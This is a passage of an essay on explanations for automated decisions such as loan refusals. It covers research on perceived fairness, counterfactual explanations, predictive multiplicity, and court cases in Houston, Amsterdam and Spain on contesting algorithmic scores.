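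There is more agreement that felt understanding is a poor measure. In one experiment described by Shymanski and colleagues, people rated their own understanding lower after taking a test. In the interviews by Schmude and colleagues, nine participants were more confident about their vote after half an hour of questions and answers, but only four felt that they understood the system better, and six felt that they understood it less. One job seeker said, "Because we talked, I realized that I don't understand it." That person had probably learned something, but the conversation would have counted as a failure in a satisfaction survey.

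### When an explanation makes a system look fair

How fair people consider an algorithm depends heavily on whether it decides in their favor. For *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2020), researchers told online workers that an algorithm had reviewed their work record and that they had passed or failed a qualification. The results were random, but the workers were told the decisions were about them, so they were closer to real decision subjects than most participants in this research are. Those who failed rated the algorithm about one point less fair on a seven-point scale than those who passed.

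The style of explanation seems to matter less. Binns and colleagues followed their interviews with two online experiments on imagined refusals. In the first, 325 people each saw twelve cases, with either no explanation or the same style of explanation throughout. The styles were a list of the factors that influenced the decision, the changes that would have altered the result, a similar past customer, and statistics about people of the same age, sex or income. They made little difference to how fair people found the decisions, apart from some effects in the loan cases.

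In the second experiment, 65 people compared all four styles for the same applicant, and clear differences appeared. Explanations citing a similar past customer did worst, especially against those listing changes that would have altered the result. This may be because they make it obvious that one person is being judged by what happened to another, as happens in every statistical model. A refused borrower usually gets only one explanation, so the first experiment is closer to their situation.

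A high fairness rating is welcome only if the system is fair. The review *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2021) describes a study in which explanations that showed similar cases, or stated what would have changed the result, were better at exposing unequal treatment. Explanations that listed the factors influencing the result, or gave group statistics, made people more confident that they understood the model and therefore more inclined to think it fair. An institution that chose its explanation format by customer satisfaction could end up with the one least likely to reveal unequal treatment.

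Expertise doesn't necessarily protect people from misleading explanations. *How do I fool you?* (2019) tested 41 domain experts on a model that people distrusted when they could see how it worked. Misleading explanations led experts to trust it, and their trust depended mostly on whether race and gender appeared in the explanation. The invented lender could produce the same effect by truthfully listing three harmless-looking features, even if one of them stood in for age.

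Explanations can also affect people who never see them. *Explainability's Gain is Optimality's Loss?* (2022) reports a field experiment at a European public employment agency from October 2019 to June 2020. Counsellors assessed each newly registered job seeker's risk and then saw a model's assessment, sometimes with SHAP values. The paper concludes that explanations can let a decision-maker's biases into the result, because people become more confident when an explanation matches what they already believed. This is one of the few studies of real decisions, but only the counsellors saw the explanations, so it can't show what a job seeker would have understood.

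### Short letters and full accounts

European law calls for explanations to be concise as well as meaningful, but a short explanation can invite mistaken conclusions. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) gives the hypothetical example of a loan applicant who learns that her account balance was too low and what balance would have been enough. She will naturally assume that a slightly different balance would also be enough and that a higher one would be even better, but neither is certain with a complex model. The paper proposes adding an "Explanation Card" to this kind of counterfactual explanation. The lender in the example could cover the point with the sentence "More income never lowers your score."

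People may welcome the extra sentence. In *Informative Semi-Factuals for XAI* (2026), participants read about imaginary loan applicants and compared two versions of an "even if" explanation, which describes a change that would have made no difference. The short version might tell the invented lender's applicant that the lender would have refused the loan even at an income of 3,500 euros. The fuller version would add that the two open debts are the reason. Participants found the fuller version more useful in 80 percent of comparisons for refused loans and 69 percent for approved ones. The pension experiment is a reason not to treat these usefulness ratings as proof of understanding.

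One lawyer interviewed by State and colleagues suggested a layered explanation, with a short answer first and more detail for anyone who clicks through. This fits what people ask for, because few want everything and their questions differ. Someone who only wants to get the loan next year can stop after the first layer. But an institution could put the facts most damaging to itself in a layer that hardly anyone opens.

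Interactive explanations let people change the inputs or ask questions. Zhang, An and colleagues (2025) report in *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* that static explanations still predominate. The evidence for interactive ones is inconsistent. Schmude and colleagues cite an experiment on student admissions in which interactive explanations improved lay people's comprehension, and a later one on car insurance that found the opposite. The researchers who ran the later experiment suspected that the difference in topic explained the conflicting results. If so, a lender can't rely on results from universities or insurers.

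The invented lender could instead test its own letter by giving a short version to one group of volunteers and a layered version to another, then asking both groups whether someone with 3,500 euros a month, one open debt and five years of credit history would get the loan. The correct answer is yes, with a score of exactly 60 points.

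## Whether an explanation lets a person challenge the decision

An applicant who understands a lender's formula and can correctly predict its next decision may still be unable to show that the last one was wrong. Advice on recourse doesn't help, because it assumes that the refusal was correct. Freiesleben and colleagues ask what evidence should make an institution reverse a decision, and conclude that the usual explanation methods do not provide it.

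### Wrong about the person, or about the features

A lender wants to lend to people who will repay, but it can't know in advance who will. It therefore estimates each applicant's chance of repaying and approves those whose estimate is above a threshold, τ. The outcome y is 1 if the applicant would repay and 0 if not, and p(x) is the true share of people with features x who repay. A refusal is wrong about the person if y = 1, and wrong about what the person's features warrant if p(x) > τ. The lender knows neither y nor p(x). It has only the features in its file, x̃, and its model's estimate, p̂(x̃), so it refuses when p̂(x̃) ≤ τ.

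Suppose the lender requires at least a 90 percent chance of repayment, and 80 percent of people with the applicant's features repay. Refusing all of them correctly applies the lender's rule, even though eight in ten would have repaid.

Both tests use the lender's own standards because most disputes never reach a court, so people have to persuade the lender. A lender that wants reliable borrowers should change its decision when someone shows they are one. The tests don't cover complaints that the standards themselves are wrong, for example that a 90 percent threshold is too strict. They also work less well if the lender would rather lose a good customer than reopen a file.

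In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, Huang and Grote (2026) point out that a person who contests a decision has to find the mistake, while developers have to show that a model is reliable overall.

### When an explanation clashes with common sense

Explanations seem useful for contesting decisions because people can compare them with what they already believe, as Selbst and Barocas suggested. Freiesleben and colleagues found an example in the German loan data. They trained a large decision tree that refused an applicant who asked to borrow 1,344 but would have approved the same person for 1,382. LIME also gave the requested amount a positive weight. Hardly anyone thinks asking for more money should make a loan easier to get.

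If that intuition is right, the model is wrong somewhere near this applicant, but the error may be at 1,382 rather than in the refusal at 1,344. A numerical example, slightly adapted from one of the paper's counterexamples, shows how. The only feature, x, runs from 0 to 1 and equals the true chance of repaying. The lender approves anyone whose estimated chance is above 50 percent. Its model estimates the chance as 2x when x is below 0.5, and as 2 − 2x otherwise.

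| x | True chance | Model's estimate | Lender's decision | Warranted decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 20% | 40% | Refuse | Refuse |
| 0.26 | 26% | 52% | Approve | Refuse |
| 0.55 | 55% | 90% | Approve | Approve |
| 0.60 | 60% | 80% | Approve | Approve |

The applicant at 0.20 learns from a counterfactual that someone almost identical, at 0.26, would have got the loan. The applicant may rightly believe that two people this similar deserve the same decision. But the lender should refuse both, so its mistake is that it would approve the person at 0.26.

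LIME can establish even less. At 0.60, it would correctly show that the model's estimate falls as x rises, although the true chance increases. Every decision between 0.50 and 0.70 is still right, even though the estimates are wrong.

The paper also examines Anchors, a method that looks for a few facts about the applicant that almost always fix the result, even if other features change within some range. For the invented lender, an anchor would be "an income of at most 3,000 euros and at least two open debts", which guarantees refusal for anyone with less than ten years of credit history. The applicant might believe that nine years of history should be enough for a loan regardless of debts. If so, the lender is wrong to refuse the people covered by the anchor who have at least nine years of history, but this applicant has only five.

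Such clashes can still be worth reporting. The tree in the German example classified about 68 percent of test cases correctly, while approving everyone would have been correct in about 70 percent. A regulator who saw the explanation would have good reason to examine the model, even though the applicant couldn't use the explanation to reverse the refusal.

### Evidence that could reverse a refusal

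Freiesleben and colleagues identify other evidence that can justify a reversal, and each kind requires the institution to provide something.

| Evidence | What the institution provides | In the loan case |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong feature values | The data it used, and a limited number of trial runs with other values | The file lists two debts that the applicant has paid off |
| Overlooked evidence | A way to submit facts the model does not use, and someone to consider them | The applicant has 50,000 euros in savings |
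| Predictive multiplicity | How a random sample of equally good models would decide | 35 of 100 such models would approve |

Wrong feature values are the most straightforward ground for a challenge. The applicant sees the two debts in the file, proves that they no longer exist, and asks the lender to run the model without them. The score is now 60, and the lender could resist the challenge only by doubting its own model. The paper calls these trial runs "what-if" access. Huang and Grote find ordinary counterfactuals an inefficient way to detect data errors, so they similarly propose letting people test a limited number of their own.

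The case for considering overlooked evidence rests on the principle that people should base their beliefs on everything they know. Freiesleben and colleagues offer a proof that, with ideal models, adding evidence never increases the expected number of wrong decisions. This is true for a threshold of 50 percent but can fail for a stricter one. Suppose a lender requires a 90 percent chance of repayment, and 100 applicants each have a 92 percent chance. It approves them all and expects 8 defaults. New evidence then shows that 50 of them are certain to repay and the other 50 have an 84 percent chance. The lender now refuses those 50, of whom 42 would be expected to repay, so its expected mistakes rise from 8 to 42. It is still better off by its own standards, because a 90 percent threshold implies that one default is as bad as nine mistaken refusals.

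So extra evidence should improve decisions by the lender's own measure, but it can hurt applicants as well as help them. The lender also has no model that includes savings, so the applicant must argue that 50,000 euros in savings raises the chance of repayment enough to change the decision, and an employee must judge that argument.

### When equally good models disagree

Predictive multiplicity is the least familiar ground. Suppose that another formula, closer to the lender's own than the earlier rival, predicts repayment just as accurately:

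score = 35 + 10 × monthly income in thousands of euros − 5 × open debts + 1 × years of credit history

The applicant would score 35 + 30 − 10 + 5 = 60 and get the loan. The two formulas treat income and debts identically, but the second gives a higher score to everyone with less than fifteen years of credit history.

A single rival formula proves little, since someone could have searched for one that favours the applicant. Freiesleben and colleagues would have the lender repeat its development process many times, varying choices that could reasonably have gone another way, and count the results. Suppose 35 of 100 equally good models approve the applicant and 65 refuse. If the applicant's features warrant approval, the 65 are wrong. If they warrant refusal, the 35 are wrong. This gives a lower bound:

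P(a model drawn this way errs about the applicant) ≥ min(0.35, 0.65) = 0.35

The bound assumes that the figures in the file are correct and that the lender has no good reason to think its own model better than the others. It also assumes that the lender's model and the hundred alternatives are random draws from the same process, made without regard to this applicant. Because the share of models that would approve is estimated from only a hundred, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 26 to 45 percent.

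The 35 percent describes the risk in drawing a model and does not prove this refusal wrong. If the applicant's features warrant refusal, the lender drew one of the 65 models that get it right. The figure would be the same if the lender had approved the loan, and it can never exceed 50 percent. Even if all the models agreed, the refusal could still be wrong, because models trained on the same unrepresentative borrowers can share a mistake. Multiplicity alone therefore seems a better reason to have a person review the case than to reverse the decision automatically.

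Severe disagreement may also be less common than the theory allows. Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, found that similarly accurate models for predicting reoffending by prisoners agreed about individuals substantially more often than the worst-case guarantees suggested. But *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) cites earlier work which found that disagreement is most pronounced near the threshold and disproportionately affects people from minority groups.

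Singh and Castillo found that giving each prisoner the lowest risk any of the models assigned dealt effectively with the remaining arbitrariness. A lender that copied this policy would approve the applicant. It would also approve people whom 99 models in 100 refused, so it would first need to estimate the extra defaults.

European law probably does not already entitle applicants to the count of models. The Court of Justice of the EU requires an explanation of the procedure "actually applied", which does not include models the lender never used. Freiesleben and colleagues say the law arguably does entitle applicants to the count, because the GDPR tells institutions to minimise errors. The other two kinds of evidence have much clearer legal support, from the right to see one's own data and the right to express a view.

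Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026) argue in *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* that the AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to report how accurate a system is for specific persons, and that disagreement between models is a practical measure of this. Under their proposal, the developer would pass this information to the institution using the system, such as a lender. The lender could then send cases where the models disagree to an employee before refusing anyone, but the applicant might never learn of the disagreement.

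### Checking that an explanation is true

All of this is useful only if the institution tells the truth. Suppose the invented lender writes that it starts from 30 points, adds 10 for each thousand euros of income, subtracts 5 for each debt, and ignores credit history. The applicant works out 30 + 30 − 10 = 50, which matches the score in the letter, so their own figures can't reveal that the letter is false. A comparison with another applicant's letter could reveal it, and so could a trial run with ten years of credit history, because the real formula gives 60 and the false one gives 50.

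From 2011 to 2015, a school district in Houston, Texas, rated many of its teachers with a program from the software company SAS that compared their students' progress in standardised tests with the state average. The district used low scores as grounds for dismissal. In its *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017), the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas found that teachers had no meaningful way to make sure their scores were correct.

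The district gave teachers a general description of the method, a guide to reading their reports and a list of the students who counted towards their scores. But SAS kept its code secret even from the district, which did not check the scores itself. The teachers' expert could not reproduce the scores, despite having far more access to the code than any teacher would. The district also told teachers that correcting one score would mean paying to rerun the analysis for everyone, which might change their colleagues' scores too. The judge concluded that nobody could verify one score without the data behind all of them.

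He relied on a 1982 case about two air traffic controllers who lost their jobs over a drug test after the laboratory's samples had been destroyed. An appeal court had held that the controllers were entitled to test the samples themselves, and that a description of the laboratory's methods was not enough. SAS could keep its trade secrets, but the district would then have to stop dismissing people on the basis of secret scores.

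The ruling allowed this claim to go to trial and rejected the teachers' other claims, including that the scores were an irrational measure of teaching. The Constitution permits governments to use imprecise measures, so the teachers could demand a way to check the calculation but not a better measure. The district settled in October 2017. *Good News VAM Is Dead in Houston* (Ravitch, 2017) reproduces the union's press release, according to which the district agreed not to dismiss teachers over such scores as long as the teachers could not independently test or challenge them. A customer of a private lender could not rely on the same argument, because the constitutional guarantee of due process restricts only public authorities.

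Drivers for the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola used the GDPR instead. In 2021 a Dutch court ordered Ola to disclose the main criteria behind its automatic penalties for invalid rides, so that drivers could check whether the processing was correct and lawful (EU Law Analysis, 2021). The Amsterdam Court of Appeal decided three further cases in April 2023. *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023) explains that the companies had to disclose the factors they considered and the general weight of each. The judges accepted that trade secrets could limit disclosure but rejected them as a reason to withhold everything.

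Some of the Uber drivers had lost their accounts over alleged fraud. Uber said that employees in Kraków had investigated each case, but the judges found no evidence that these investigations were much more than symbolic, according to WageIndicator's *April 2023*. They ordered Uber to hand over the personal data behind the decisions in a form that let drivers verify it. Such data could reveal a trip that Uber had recorded wrongly. One driver got nothing under the rules on automated decisions because Uber had interviewed the driver before closing the account, according to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*.

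A later case went further under a different law, Spain's freedom of information law. Spain uses a program called BOSCO to check who qualifies for a discount on electricity bills. In 2019 Civio, a Spanish transparency organisation, revealed that errors in BOSCO had kept eligible people from receiving the discount, as it recounts in *Towards transparency of automated decisions*. The government refused to release the source code, but in September 2025 Spain's Supreme Court, the Tribunal Supremo, ordered its release in *Sentencia núm. 1119/2025*.

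This kind of disclosure lets experts check a system on behalf of everyone it affects. It works well for BOSCO, which tests whether applicants meet fixed conditions. Source code alone would reveal less about a machine learning model, whose behaviour also depends on the numbers it learned from past cases. *Hidden automated decisions for social services* (Vink, 2026) reports that Civio is now preparing requests about algorithms in social security and public employment services.

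### Gaming, secrecy and cost

Institutions object that people will use disclosures to cheat. Uber, for example, argued that information about its fraud checks would help drivers get around them. This is a serious objection to publishing exact fraud-detection rules, but a much weaker one to showing drivers their own trip records. Among the proposals for loans, trial runs carry the greatest risk, because an applicant could use them to find out which false entry would get the loan approved. The lender can limit the number of runs and ask for proof before it changes a file.

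Trial runs, like interactive tools for finding recourse, also threaten secrecy, because a few results are enough to work out a simple formula. Answering "yes" or "no" instead of giving scores would slow this down. Security arguments for secrecy also deserve scrutiny. Civio's *The Spanish National Court again rejects opening the source code* (2024) describes how a lower court in the BOSCO case accepted a government report claiming that knowledge of the code would let attackers mine cryptocurrency and reach the tax agency's data. The Supreme Court later ordered the code's release anyway.

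The amount of work depends on the evidence. Showing people their own data takes little effort. Training a hundred versions of a small credit model is manageable, and Frohnapfel and colleagues think such a check may even be feasible during an audit, but it would take a lot of computing power for a very large model. Considering extra evidence takes staff time in every case. Freiesleben and colleagues reply that if an institution can't support people who want to contest its decisions, it may be questionable whether it should automate those decisions. Their argument is persuasive for loans and jobs, but less so for decisions with small consequences.

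### How many people contest, and how many succeed

A right to contest does little for people who never use it. The Houston opinion mentions twelve teachers who, according to the union, lost permanent contracts over low scores. All twelve resigned, retired or moved to another post without going through termination proceedings. The successful challenges in Houston, Amsterdam and Madrid all had the support of an organisation that could pay for lawyers and experts and keep going for years.

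There seem to be no general figures on how often people challenge algorithmic decisions or how often they win. Court victories are a poor guide to the success rate because organisations tend to bring strong cases. Winning may also bring less than the person wanted. The Houston district had already stopped using the scores when it settled. The Amsterdam cases were about access to information, so winning did not by itself restore drivers' accounts, and Uber was slow to provide even the information. In October 2023 a court ordered Uber to pay 584,000 euros for failing to comply, plus 4,000 for each further day, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023).

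Lenders could publish how many refusals people contested, on what grounds, and how many the lender reversed. A low number of reversals might mean that a lender makes few mistakes or that it rarely takes challenges seriously. A regulator could find out which by having an independent reviewer check a random sample of refusals, including uncontested ones.
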